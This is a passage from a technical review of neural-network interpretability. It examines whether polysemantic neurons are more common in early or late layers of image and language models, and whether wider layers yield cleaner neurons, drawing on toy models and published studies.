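A late layer can be both more selective and more polysemantic than an early one. For example, an early layer might have 100 channels that each detect edges at one orientation. Edges occur in every class, so each channel has a selectivity close to 0, but none is polysemantic. A late layer might have 60 channels that each respond to a single dog breed and 40 that each respond equally to a dog breed and a type of car. With 1,000 classes, every channel in the late layer has a selectivity of at least 0.998, but 40% of them are polysemantic.

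Counts of object detectors have the same problem, because Network Dissection keeps only the best-matching label for each unit, so all 100 late channels could count as detectors. Zhou and colleagues' displayed detectors in GoogLeNet's layer 4e include one unit that responds to horses and dogs and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. They describe these as generalizations, which is plausible for horses and dogs, but white ellipsoids and jets could be one shape or two unrelated things.

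Some evidence also suggests that unselective early channels are useful. When Morcos and colleagues disabled channels one at a time in the CIFAR-10 network, disabling the more selective ones tended to affect performance less (the correlation was −0.43), and the early layers accounted for most of this relationship. This would be expected if the least selective early channels detect general features, such as edges, that every class depends on. It doesn't prove that these channels are monosemantic, because disabling a channel that detects several unrelated features could also hurt performance.

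The AlexNet counts are harder to reconcile with the InceptionV1 claim. The share of units with a valid one-phrase description rose from 59% in conv1 to 76% in conv5. Describing a unit with one phrase is close to judging it monosemantic, so we'd expect this share to fall if late layers were more polysemantic.

It might not, partly because the test was lenient towards mixed units. Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images for each unit and asked whether the phrase described most of them. A unit with eight images of dogs and seven of metal poles could therefore pass as a dog detector.

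The test may also have underrated early units. A unit without a valid description might respond to several things, or to one pattern that is hard to put into words. Even for conv1 texture units that had passed the test, raters in a second check accepted only 68% of the human-written descriptions, compared with 96% in conv5.

The patches also came only from the strongest activations. Mu and Andreas had found that 31% of neurons were polysemantic at their highest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) examined the whole range of activation and put the figure at about 85%. If weak activations add more unrelated concepts in late layers than in early ones, a study based on the strongest activations could get the direction of the trend wrong.

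Differences between the networks might also explain why the results for AlexNet and InceptionV1 differ. The AlexNet in the table was trained on scenes, while the usual InceptionV1 was trained on ImageNet's objects, and AlexNet has only five convolutional layers.

### ResNet-50's last two stages

The best quantitative support for polysemanticity increasing with depth comes from the Polysemanticity Index, published in 2025. Gupta and Kumar calculated it for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using Tiny ImageNet images enlarged to the network's input size. They scored every channel in layer3 and layer4, the last two of the network's four stages. Layer4 has 2,048 channels.

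The index is high if the 50 image patches that most activate a channel form separate clusters that match class labels and text descriptions. Gupta and Kumar compared each of these three properties with a null model, which is a version of the data that should contain no real structure:

- For separation, they rotated the patches' CLIP vectors at random.
- For class labels, they shuffled which patch belonged to which cluster.
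- For text descriptions, they matched the clusters against unrelated text or shuffled the matches.

They used 20 random versions for each.

Scores were higher in layer4 than in layer3, with layer4's median above layer3's 75th percentile. A two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave a p-value far below one in a million.

With this many channels, a tiny p-value doesn't imply a large effect. Layer3 and layer4 of a standard ResNet-50 have 1,024 and 2,048 channels, so a gap of about 10 percentage points in the share of channels below some score is enough for a p-value of one in a million. The percentiles are more informative. Layer3's 75th-percentile score is below layer4's median, so the gap at that score is more than 25 points. This is a substantial shift, although the test treats the channels as independent samples and they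 all come from one trained network.

The result doesn't show how polysemantic early layers are. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, and layer3 ends after the 13th. If Gupta and Kumar used the output of each stage, as the figure of 2,048 channels suggests, they compared a layer about 81% of the way through the network with one at the end. They could have found the same result if polysemanticity fell over the first half of the network and rose only at the end.

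The index also doesn't show what share of channels are polysemantic, because it has no cut-off between clean and mixed channels. A high score is strong evidence that the patches that most activate a channel fall into a few easily named groups, which is one particular kind of mixing. Gupta and Kumar's example is channel 1680 in layer4, whose patches split about 54 to 46 between column-like structures and foliage. Channel 1721, which consistently fires on dog faces, scores lower.

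Typical features of the highest-scoring channels were fur, stripes, latticework and arches in layer3, and dog faces, car wheels and bird wings in layer4. A layer3 channel that mixed three kinds of stripe would probably have a low score, because the three groups would have similar names and wouldn't correspond to classes. A layer4 channel that mixed dog faces and car wheels to the same degree would get a high score.

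The separate parts of the index could in principle show whether nameability explains the shift. Gupta and Kumar report how well each part distinguishes real channels from the null model, as the probability that a random real channel scores higher than a random null one:

| | layer3 | layer4 |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of clusters | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| Match with class labels | 0.890 | 0.934 |
| Match with text descriptions | 0.820 | 0.874 |
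| Whole index | 0.940 | 0.987 |

All three parts increase by similar amounts. The increase in separation is interesting because that part uses neither labels nor names. However, rotation preserves distances, so the null model for separation is faulty and the increase is inconclusive.

### Rare features, crowded layers and easy names

Elhage and colleagues attribute the InceptionV1 trend to sparsity. High-level features are rarer than low-level ones (a floppy ear is less common than an edge), so they can share neurons with little interference.

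Toy models support the mechanism. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) studied how a small network should divide its limited dimensions among features. In their model, the best solution tends to represent the most important features monosemantically, make less important ones share dimensions, and ignore the least important. Sharing is more common when the inputs are sparser or have higher kurtosis (more frequent extreme values). Late features might therefore share neurons more, because a floppy-ear detector is rarely active and helps with fewer images than an edge detector does.

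The premise that late features are rarer is plausible, and the labelled images used for Network Dissection give it some rough support. On average, each of the 11 colour labels appears in 59,250 images, each of the 234 part labels in 854 and each of the 584 object labels in 491. These figures partly reflect the labelling method, since software labelled colours in every image while people labelled objects in only some. They also describe human concepts, which may not be the features a network learns.

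Late layers may also represent more features, which *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* offers as a possible explanation for the polysemanticity it found in InceptionV3. But late layers usually have more neurons too, so the average neuron represents more features only if the number of features grows faster than the number of neurons. In ResNet-50, the number of output channels grows eightfold, from 256 in the first stage to 2,048 in the last, and nobody knows whether the number of features grows by more than that.

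AlexNet is an exception because conv5 has a third fewer units than conv4. If conv5 represents at least as many features, each unit should represent more of them on average, and we might expect a smaller share of units to have a valid one-phrase description. But that share rose from 67% in conv4 to 76% in conv5. Perhaps conv5 doesn't represent more features per unit, or perhaps the extra features don't show up in the strongest activations. The number of features per unit isn't the only thing that affects whether people can describe a unit.

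In real networks, existing evidence can't separate the effect of features being rarer from the effect of there being more of them, because both rarity and number probably increase with depth and no one has measured either directly. The two can be separated in toy models. In Elhage and colleagues' network with five features, rarity alone was enough to cause superposition, but this doesn't show that rarity causes the trend in InceptionV1.

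The automatic method's vocabulary has 58 labels for colours and textures and ten times as many for objects, so the method was likely to find more detectors in late layers. The vocabulary also accounts for most of the improvement in the automatic labels between conv1 and conv5, since human-written labels improved far less. The vocabulary can't explain why more late units had valid human-written descriptions, but that may be because people find objects easier to describe than textures.

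It is much harder to tell whether late neurons mix more features or just mix features that are easier to name. The 2025 index combines the two by design. Its separation score would be more useful with a null model that actually scrambled the distances between patches. Even then, CLIP learned from images paired with text, so its vectors may separate a dog from a car more cleanly than one kind of stripe from another.

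## In transformer language models, which layers hold the most polysemantic neurons?

In the Pythia models, early layers probably hold the most polysemantic neurons. Neurons there often respond to many unrelated word sequences, while some neurons in the middle layers seem to detect a single thing, such as French text.

Whether other language models follow this pattern is less clear. In the OPT models, many neurons in early layers detect just one word. In GPT-2 XL, neurons in later layers are harder to explain than those in early layers. In three newer models, the number of meanings per neuron hardly changes with depth.

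### Word pairs in Pythia's early layers

Gurnee and colleagues searched seven Pythia models for neurons that detect compound words. They chose 21 word pairs that mean something different together than apart, such as "social security", "prime factors", "blood pressure" and "living room". They excluded pairs in which one word made the other easy to guess.

For each pair, they collected 2,000 short passages ending with the pair, 4,000 ending with the first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending with the second word preceded by a different word. A neuron that detects only the word "security" would fail this test, because it would also fire on "national security".

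For every compound word, the researchers found many individual neurons that passed the test almost perfectly. On a much wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences, so the first test alone could have wrongly suggested that early layers are full of clean detectors. Neuron 111 of the smallest model, described earlier, is one of these neurons. The researchers also show this behaviour in neuron 0 of layer 1 in all seven models. That index looks like an arbitrary choice, which suggests that such neurons are common.

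A network can still recover a phrase by adding up the activations of several of these neurons, as in the earlier example of "social security". Each of those three neurons fires more strongly on the whole phrase than on either word with another partner, but sometimes fires even more strongly on unrelated text. Suppose each neuron fires at 5 on the phrase and at up to 8 on other text, and no other text activates more than one of the three. The phrase then produces a total of 15, while other text produces at most 8. Gurnee and colleagues give examples from layers 1 to 3 of the billion-parameter model for all 21 compound words.

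In Pythia, the attention and MLP parts of each block run in parallel, so the first MLP layer (layer 0) receives only the current token and can't detect word pairs. The evidence for heavy polysemanticity therefore starts at the second layer.

The neurons could also look mixed only because the layer's features don't line up with them. To test this, the researchers compared the 50 best neurons for each compound word with the 50 best directions from a random mixture of neurons. The individual neurons did better, and usually between one and five of them stood out, as we'd expect if each feature uses a few particular neurons.

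Gurnee and colleagues argue that the layers must represent more features than they have neurons, though they don't measure this. For example, they think GPT-3 probably has information about more people than it has neurons (5 million), and it has to recognize most names from several tokens in sequence.

### Why word sequences can share neurons

Two features that share a neuron can interfere in two ways. If only one is present, later layers have to distinguish it from the other. If both are present, their effects add up, and later layers have to distinguish the total from one feature at double strength. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the second problem is much harder, because the network has to treat medium and high activations alike while distinguishing both from low ones.

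The second problem also becomes rare much faster than the first as features become rarer. If two independent features each occur with probability $p$, exactly one is present with probability $2p(1-p)$, and both with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.1$, these are 18% and 1%. At $p = 0.001$, they are about 0.2% and 0.0001%. The benefit of representing a feature is also roughly proportional to $p$, so for rare features it falls no faster than the harm from the first problem, and much more slowly than the harm from the second. Word sequences of the same length are never active together, so the second problem doesn't arise for them.

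Word sequences are also easy to detect with confidence. A neuron for "social security" only has to detect that the previous token was "social" and the current one is "security". Its activation can therefore be much higher when the phrase is present than when it isn't, so some interference is tolerable. Whether a passage is in French depends on many small clues, so a network may represent it more like a probability. Moderate interference could then be mistaken for moderate evidence of French.

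This makes it plausible that early layers contain more polysemantic neurons, but showing that they do would require evidence about all the neurons in each layer, not only those that researchers looked for.

### Large weights and negative biases

Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence of this kind in the weights. They started from an idealized case in which a network stores $n$ mutually exclusive features in two dimensions, as $n$ points evenly spaced around a circle of radius $r$. A layer of $n$ ReLU neurons recovers the features. Each neuron's weight vector has length $r$ and points towards one feature, and the neuron should output 1 for that feature and 0 for every other.

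The features hardest to exclude are the two neighbours on the circle. If $b$ is the bias, the neuron needs

$$r^2 + b = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad r^2\cos(2\pi/n) + b = 0$$

which gives

$$r^2 = \frac{1}{1-\cos(2\pi/n)}, \qquad b = 1 - r^2$$

As the circle becomes more crowded, the neuron needs larger weights to magnify the small differences between neighbours, and a more negative bias to cancel what the neighbours contribute:

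| Features in two dimensions | Length of the weights | Bias | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | −0.45 | −0.54 |
| 10 | 2.3 | −4.2 | −9.7 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 | −11,400 |

(The formula that the paper prints for the product is actually the formula for the bias alone, but both fall as $n$ grows.)

Gurnee and colleagues measured the product of input weight norm and bias for every neuron in all seven Pythia models. Neurons in the early layers stood out for their large weights and large negative biases, which the researchers take as a sign that the first 25% of MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest.

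In the idealized case, every neuron is monosemantic, and the features are crowded only in the two dimensions that the neurons read from. Large weights and a negative bias could therefore belong to a monosemantic neuron that reads from a crowded residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their construction describes superposition in the residual stream. They expect crowding in the residual stream and crowding in the neurons to occur together, but they call the weights only suggestive evidence and say that something other than superposition could explain them.

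Later work makes the sign harder to interpret. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting points to find universal neurons, whose activations closely match those of some neuron in the other copies, much like the Rosetta neurons described earlier. Universal neurons typically had larger weights and more negative biases than other neurons in the same layer. But they also looked unusually monosemantic, since they were inactive most of the time and occasionally fired very strongly, as a detector of one rare feature would.

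That comparison was within layers, so it doesn't contradict the difference between layers in Pythia. But it suggests that large weights and negative biases may indicate neurons that fire rarely and sharply, whether they detect one feature or many.

### Context neurons in the middle layers

Some features describe a whole passage, such as its language. Gurnee and colleagues expected these features to have dedicated neurons. They probed for nine human languages in the proceedings of the European Parliament, nine programming languages in GitHub files, and nine sources of text, such as patents and medical abstracts.

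The researchers found neurons that were active almost exclusively in one context, mostly in the middle layers. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but one neuron in layer 6 of the 16-layer Pythia model fires on it only when the code is in Go. Other neurons fire on French text or on documents from the US patent office. The researchers checked individual tokens as well as averages over passages, to make sure that a French neuron wasn't just detecting French nouns.

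They also tested whether the models use these neurons by fixing one at zero. This raised the loss (the model's prediction error) on French passages by 8% on average in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest. Loss in other contexts barely changed. This shows that the smallest model relies on the neuron for French, but the neuron could also respond to something rare in other contexts without much effect on the average loss.

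Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't claim to have proven that context neurons are monosemantic. Even the main feature is hard to define, since many of the code neurons don't fire in code comments. A neuron can also score well on a test for one feature while responding to others. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section titles, which are closely related, but the test could have missed an unrelated trigger in the same way.

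Neurons that encode context may also respond to features that probes for context wouldn't detect. A network could use the same neuron for Python code and romance novels with little interference, because the two almost never occur together. An important context feature could likewise share its neuron with a rare feature that almost never occurs alongside it.

The contrast between early and middle layers is also indirect. The researchers searched for word pairs, which led them to early layers, and for contexts, which led them mostly to middle ones, rather than judging a random sample of neurons from each layer by the same standard. Each layer of the billion-parameter model has 8,192 neurons. If a middle layer had 50 context neurons and 8,142 polysemantic ones, the search would still have found the 50.

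### Why explanation scores fall with depth in GPT-2 XL

Bills and colleagues scored GPT-4's explanations of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The scores were generally low, and Atkinson and Feucht report that they fell with depth. If low scores indicated polysemanticity, later layers would be more polysemantic, the opposite of the pattern in Pythia.

But the audit by Huang and colleagues suggests that the explainer was weak. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and its scores improved when Bills and colleagues asked it to think of counterexamples and revise its explanations. A weak explainer would lower scores at every depth, so it could account for the decline only if later neurons are also harder to describe. They could be harder to describe because they mix more features or because their features are more abstract.

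An experiment on layer 10 supports mixing as the explanation for low scores, at least in that layer. The researchers started with random directions in the layer's activations, had GPT-4 explain each one, adjusted the direction to fit its explanation better, and repeated the process. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. GPT-4 could evidently describe some of what the layer represents better through these directions than through individual neurons. The comparison is biased towards the directions, because the procedure selected them for high scores. Layer 10 is about a fifth of the way through the 48 layers, so the result can't explain why scores fall in later layers.

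Evidence from BERT, an older language model, supports the abstraction explanation. Atkinson and Feucht also describe a study by Singh, Hsu and colleagues that explained directions in BERT rather than neurons. The directions came from dictionary learning, which tries to rewrite a model's activations as a few features from a large learned set. Their explanations also got worse in later layers. Dictionary learning is meant to separate mixed features, so although it may not have done so perfectly, mixing within neurons is probably not the main cause of the decline in BERT. If the same is true of GPT-2 XL, its falling scores are weak evidence about polysemanticity.

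### Idle neurons and word detectors in OPT

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, challenge the idea that early layers are crowded. They studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use the ReLU activation function, so an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero.

Many neurons in the first half of the network never fired when tested on more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons were "dead" in this sense. The second half had no dead neurons. The early neurons that did fire did so less often than later ones.

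Voita and colleagues then looked for neurons in the first half that detect particular tokens. To qualify, a neuron had to fire at least 95% of the time on each of up to five tokens, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activations. The tokens were mostly variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter, so most of these neurons look monosemantic. The largest model had 5,351 of them. For sequences of two or three tokens, the researchers again found that larger models had more specialized neurons.

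Early layers may have fewer concepts per neuron than later ones. Simple patterns such as words are limited in number, so the network can give some of them dedicated neurons. The fine-grained meanings in later layers are too numerous for that.

This conflicts with the argument about Pythia, but the disagreement is partly about which patterns to count. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens is small enough for a large model to have a neuron for many of them, whereas the number of possible word sequences runs into the billions. An early layer could have clean detectors for common words while the rest of its neurons share a long list of phrases. The 5,351 token detectors are only about 0.2% of the largest model's neurons, which leaves plenty of room for mixed ones. (Voita and colleagues do report that a "substantial proportion" of active early neurons in the largest models respond mainly to between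 one and five tokens. Some of these fire on their tokens only in certain contexts.)

Dead neurons are also weaker evidence of spare capacity than they seem. ReLU is flat for negative inputs, so a neuron that is inactive on all the training data gets no gradient to revive it, even if the network could use it. GeLU, the activation function in Pythia and GPT-2, isn't completely flat there, which could partly explain the difference between the model families.

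The sample of text also affects how polysemantic a neuron appears. Voita and colleagues used a little over 5 million tokens to find token detectors. If a phrase occurs once in 10 million tokens, a sample of 5 million will miss it about 60% of the time. A neuron that fires on one common word and dozens of rare phrases might therefore be mistaken for a detector of that word alone. Gurnee and colleagues had the same problem with their compound words.

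Voita and colleagues counted triggering tokens only in the first half of each network. They claim that later neurons have to share more concepts, but they inferred this from how often neurons fire rather than measuring what the neurons respond to.

### What universal neurons do at each depth in GPT-2

Universal neurons show what the more recognizable neurons at each depth look like. In their 2024 study, Gurnee and colleagues compared activations over 100 million tokens, and counted a neuron as universal if its match with neurons in other copies of the model was much better than its match with random mixtures of their neurons. In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3%. Most had a clear interpretation, and the common types appeared at different depths:

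| Type of neuron | What it does | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Fires on a particular word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Position | Fires at certain positions in the text | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Previous token | Fires on the token after, for example, a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
| Syntax | Fires on plurals, negation or verb forms | Throughout |
| Prediction | Makes a set of related tokens more likely | Second half |
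| Suppression | Makes a set of related tokens less likely | Final layers |

The unigram neurons support the finding from OPT that early layers contain word detectors. But GPT-2 often has several nearly duplicate neurons for the same word, which seems wasteful. The duplicates may all respond to that word while each also responds to its own set of rarer features, or the network may average several noisy detectors of the same word. Gurnee and colleagues found very few neurons whose weights were exact copies of each other, which is consistent with both explanations. If the first is right, even these early neurons that appear to detect a single word are polysemantic.

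In GPT-2, almost all the neurons that fire on a very large share of tokens are in the first quarter of the network. These neurons look nothing like detectors, and they aren't universal. In OPT, by contrast, early neurons fire less than later ones, so results from one model family don't necessarily hold for another.

In later layers, almost all universal neurons affect the prediction of a recognizable set of tokens. For example, one neuron lowers the probability of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, and another raises the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Largely the same shift from prediction to suppression occurs in Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

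Neurons like these could easily look polysemantic to someone who sees only the text that activates them. A year can follow a sentence about a war, a football club or a scientific paper, and those sentences may have nothing else in common. This may be another reason the scores fall in GPT-2 XL, because GPT-4 had to explain each neuron from its input text without seeing the neuron's effect on the output.

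*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons, which behave similarly in different copies of a model, during training. Their share grew over time, notably in deeper layers, and those in later layers were especially likely to remain universal. Perhaps late neurons converge because every copy has to predict the same vocabulary. The study doesn't establish whether these neurons respond to only one feature.

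### Counts of meanings in newer models

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, tried to count the meanings of neurons in three recent open models. A language model reads the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and lists every pattern that might explain them. Their system splits this list into simple conditions, groups similar conditions into clusters, and counts each cluster as one meaning. It then refines an explanation step by step to raise its explanation score.

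| Model | Layer | Meanings per neuron | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 5.05 | 0.51 |
| | 10 | 5.53 | 0.39 |
| | 20 | 4.70 | 0.52 |
| | 31 | 4.48 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 2.48 | 0.66 |
| | 9 | 2.49 | 0.62 |
| | 18 | 2.22 | 0.62 |
| | 25 | 2.32 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 | 2.29 | 0.59 |
| | 9 | 2.37 | 0.57 |
| | 18 | 2.26 | 0.56 |
| | 25 | 2.42 | 0.57 |

Liu and colleagues remark that neurons become increasingly polysemantic in deeper layers, but their counts don't support this. In Llama, neurons have fewer meanings in the last layer than in layer 5. In Gemma and Qwen, the count varies by less than 0.3 and has no clear direction. (Layer 31 is the last in Llama and layer 25 the last in Gemma, but layer 25 is only about 70% of the way through Qwen.)

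The explanation scores fall with depth in Gemma, stay flat in Qwen and go up and down in Llama, so they don't show a general decline either. Refinement raised the score by about 0.05 to 0.10 at every depth without changing the number of meanings, which confirms that the score depends partly on how much work goes into the explanation.

These counts are rough. They include only patterns in the strongest activations, so they would miss most of the triggers of a neuron like Pythia's neuron 111. Clusters can also be related, so a neuron with several "meanings" may have only one feature. And if the system treats two senses of a word as two meanings, it will probably overcount most in early layers, where Ait Hou and Hwa found that the word itself matters most. The count could therefore be flat even if polysemanticity rises slightly with depth, or if early neurons mix many features in their weak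 activations.

### Why text might reverse the pattern in images

For Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, it's reasonable to believe that polysemanticity peaks in the first quarter of the network, after layer 0. The examples of polysemanticity in early layers are convincing, but the evidence that later layers have less of it is much weaker. For GPT-2 and OPT, it's safer to conclude that early layers contain some of the least polysemantic neurons, and in GPT-2 possibly some of the most polysemantic ones too. None of these studies establishes the steady rise with depth that Elhage and colleagues describe in the image network InceptionV1.

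The difference makes sense if features share neurons most when there are many of them and they are rarely active together. In an image network, late features, such as floppy ears, fit this description better than early ones, such as edges.

The individual tokens a language model takes as input are already rare. Attention can bring in the previous words, so by the second layer the network can detect phrases, which are rarer and far more numerous. Middle-layer features that span a whole passage are more like edges in images, which are common.

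The final layers also serve different functions in image classifiers and language models. An ImageNet classifier assigns each image to one of 1,000 classes, and its late features are mostly things in the picture. A language model predicts the next token from its whole vocabulary, and many of its late neurons make sets of tokens more or less likely. To judge whether those neurons are polysemantic, researchers need to look at the tokens they promote as well as the text that activates them.

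## Does a wider layer have cleaner neurons?

A wider layer usually has more clean neurons, but they don't necessarily make up a larger share of the layer. In toy models with a fixed set of features, extra neurons let more features have a neuron of their own. Once every feature has one, most further neurons go largely unused. The effect of width is less clear in real networks, because nobody knows how many features they omit for lack of capacity.

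Width should matter most if neurons are polysemantic because the layer has too few neurons for its features. If features share neurons by accident, extra width also helps, but in a different way.

### How a layer should divide its space

Scherlis and colleagues asked how a network should divide a limited number of dimensions among features of unequal importance. They call the amount of space a feature gets its capacity. If $W_i$ is the vector that represents feature $i$, its capacity is

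$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where the sum includes feature $i$ itself. A feature has a capacity of 1 if its vector is perpendicular to all the others, and 0 if the network doesn't represent it. Two features that point in opposite directions along one line have a capacity of 1/2 each. In the pentagon described earlier, with five features in two dimensions, each has a capacity of 2/5. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions.

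At the best allocation, the network can't reduce its loss by moving a little capacity from one feature to another. So a little more capacity must reduce the loss equally for every feature whose capacity is strictly between 0 and 1. A feature gets the maximum capacity of 1 if more capacity would still reduce the loss by more than this amount, and gets none if even its first bit of capacity would reduce the loss by less.

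Features share dimensions only if capacity has diminishing returns. If each extra unit of capacity is worth more than the last, giving one feature a whole dimension is better than giving two features half each.

Whether returns diminish depends on how sparse the features are. Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a small network that has to compute $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its importance. The neurons square their inputs. If the features are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the expected loss is

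$$(k-1)\sum_i \left(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 - v_i\right)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j}(W_i \cdot W_j)^2$$

where $k$ is the kurtosis, the average of $x_i^4$. The first part is the error in how strongly the network represents each feature, and the second is the interference between features.

A normally distributed feature has a kurtosis of 3. A feature that is zero 99% of the time and normally distributed otherwise has a kurtosis of 300. At a kurtosis that high, the first part of the loss matters far more than the second, so the network should accept some interference to represent more features. If the kurtosis is 3 or less, sharing never helps, so the network should represent the most important features in full and ignore the rest.

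When the kurtosis is above 3, the best capacity for each feature is

$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}$$

with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. Here $\lambda$ is a threshold that depends on the number of dimensions. Features more important than $\lambda$ get a dimension each, and features less important than $2\lambda/(k-1)$ get nothing. The ones in between share. With a kurtosis of 11, features share if their importance is between $0.2\lambda$ and $\lambda$. With a kurtosis of 101, the range is from $0.02\lambda$ to $\lambda$, so sparser features share more.

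Adding dimensions lowers $\lambda$, which has two effects. Some features that used to share now get a dimension of their own, and some that the network used to ignore now start to share. Suppose there are 5,000 features with importances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and a kurtosis of 11. The formula then gives approximately:

| Dimensions | Features with their own dimension | Features that share | Features ignored | Share of dimensions with one feature |
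|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | almost none | 50% |
| 4,000 | 2,450 | 2,550 | 0 | 61% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Widening the layer from 1,000 dimensions to 2,000 doubles the number of features with their own dimension, but those features still take up only half the layer. The share starts to rise when there are no more features to add. If a real network still leaves out many features, widening it might not make its neurons any cleaner on average.

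However, a dimension isn't necessarily a neuron. The output of this small network is a sum of squares, which stays the same if you rotate the neurons' activations, so a feature with a capacity of 1 could be spread over several neurons. The theory describes how many neurons could be monosemantic if training aligned each of these features with a single neuron.

### Widening a toy network

Jermyn and colleagues tested width directly, using the toy task described earlier. A network receives 64 numbers and has to recover 512 features from them. Each feature is active 1/64 of the time, so about eight are active at once. The neurons sit in a separate layer between the input and the output, so the researchers could change the number of neurons without changing the task.

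To measure how monosemantic a neuron was, they turned on one feature at a time at full strength, then divided the neuron's largest activation by the sum of its activations over all 512 features. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and they counted neurons scoring above 0.999 as monosemantic. This threshold is strict, since a neuron that fires at 10 for one feature and at 0.02 for another would fail.

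Jermyn and colleagues trained networks with between 16 and at least 1,024 neurons. The loss fell as they added neurons, until there were about as many neurons as features, and then barely improved. The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising after that, but their share of all neurons peaked at one neuron per feature. They suspect the share would have risen further in the largest networks with more training, because the number of monosemantic neurons was still rising after the loss had levelled off.

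A peak there isn't surprising. If each of the 512 features has one clean neuron, these neurons fill a 512-neuron layer but make up only half of a 1,024-neuron layer. The other half needn't mix features in any important way. In one set of networks with 1,024 neurons, most of the neurons that weren't monosemantic had small weights and contributed little to the output. Sixty-five had clearly positive biases and responded to many features.

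The number of these strongly polysemantic neurons grew with the size of the input, from 33 when the network received 32 numbers to 130 when it received 128. Jermyn and colleagues found that these neurons mostly compute a rough linear estimate of all the features together, which adjusts how confident the network is in its output. There's no obvious reason why extra width would make neurons that do this less polysemantic.

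The size of the input also limits how far extra neurons can help. When the researchers made features more frequent, the networks became more polysemantic, and almost no monosemantic neurons were left by the time about 128 features were active at once. The networks had only 64 inputs, and no number of neurons can exactly recover 128 active features from 64 mixed numbers. Scherlis and colleagues found that networks should share dimensions *less* when features are more frequent, but in their model the bottleneck is the number of neurons rather than the number of inputs.

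The equivalent in a transformer would be a crowded residual stream. If the stream is too narrow, adding neurons to an MLP layer that reads from it might not make the layer's neurons much cleaner.

Wider layers also need more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce this by removing connections at random, but doing so raised the loss so much that fully connected networks did better with the same amount of computation. Researchers have since revisited the idea in wide transformers whose weights are mostly zero.

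### Choosing between solutions of similar loss

Toy networks trained at a higher learning rate had more monosemantic neurons but the same loss. Jermyn and colleagues noticed that these neurons had moderately negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias probably helps keep a neuron inactive when it receives only weak interference from other features.

This suggested a way to get clean neurons on purpose. The researchers started the biases near −1 instead of near 0. The typical input to a neuron at the start of training is only about 1/8, so at first no neuron fires and the network can't learn. They made the biases decay slowly towards zero until some neurons began to fire and the network could learn. They switched off the decay for the second half of training so that the final network would be a solution to the original problem.

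With this method, the networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested. The starting bias didn't matter much as long as it was below about −1/8. Above that, the number of monosemantic neurons fell quickly as the bias approached zero. The method probably works because a neuron that starts with a negative bias fires at first only for the few features that activate it most strongly, so it learns to represent those rather than a mixture of many features.

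Whether clean neurons cost anything depended on the width:

| Neurons | Loss with a negative starting bias, compared with a starting bias near 0 |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | About the same |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Slightly lower |

Jermyn and colleagues claim that their method can produce cleaner neurons without raising the loss, even in a network that has more features than neurons. But their results at 256 and 384 neurons suggest that it raises the loss slightly. They tentatively conclude that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons. That fits the higher loss at those widths, but not the polysemantic networks with 1,024 neurons described earlier.

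The method was less reliable on a harder task, in which the network had to output the absolute value of each feature. More monosemantic networks had lower losses, but producing them required a higher learning rate or a slower decay as well as a negative starting bias.

These results complicate comparisons between narrow and wide networks. If both networks use the same learning rate and starting biases, those settings might suit one width better than the other. A difference in polysemanticity could then have little to do with the number of neurons.

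### Sharing by accident

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2024) describes how features can come to share a neuron even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. At the start of training, a network's weights are random, so each feature excites some neurons slightly more than others. Training tends to strengthen the connection between a feature and the neuron it already excites most. If two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes, both excite the same neuron most, that neuron may end up representing both.

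An earlier post on the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, demonstrates this in a small model with $n$ features and $m$ neurons, where $m$ is at least $n$. Each input contains exactly one feature, and the network has to reproduce it. Feature $i$ has a weight $W_{ik}$ for each neuron $k$, and the network uses the same weights to read features in and to write them out. Its output is $\text{ReLU}(WW^{\top}x)$. The loss for feature $i$ is

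$$\left(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\text{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2 + \beta\sum_k |W_{ik}|$$

The first part is small if the network reproduces the feature at full strength. The second penalizes overlap with other features. The third is an L1 penalty, which pushes every weight towards zero.

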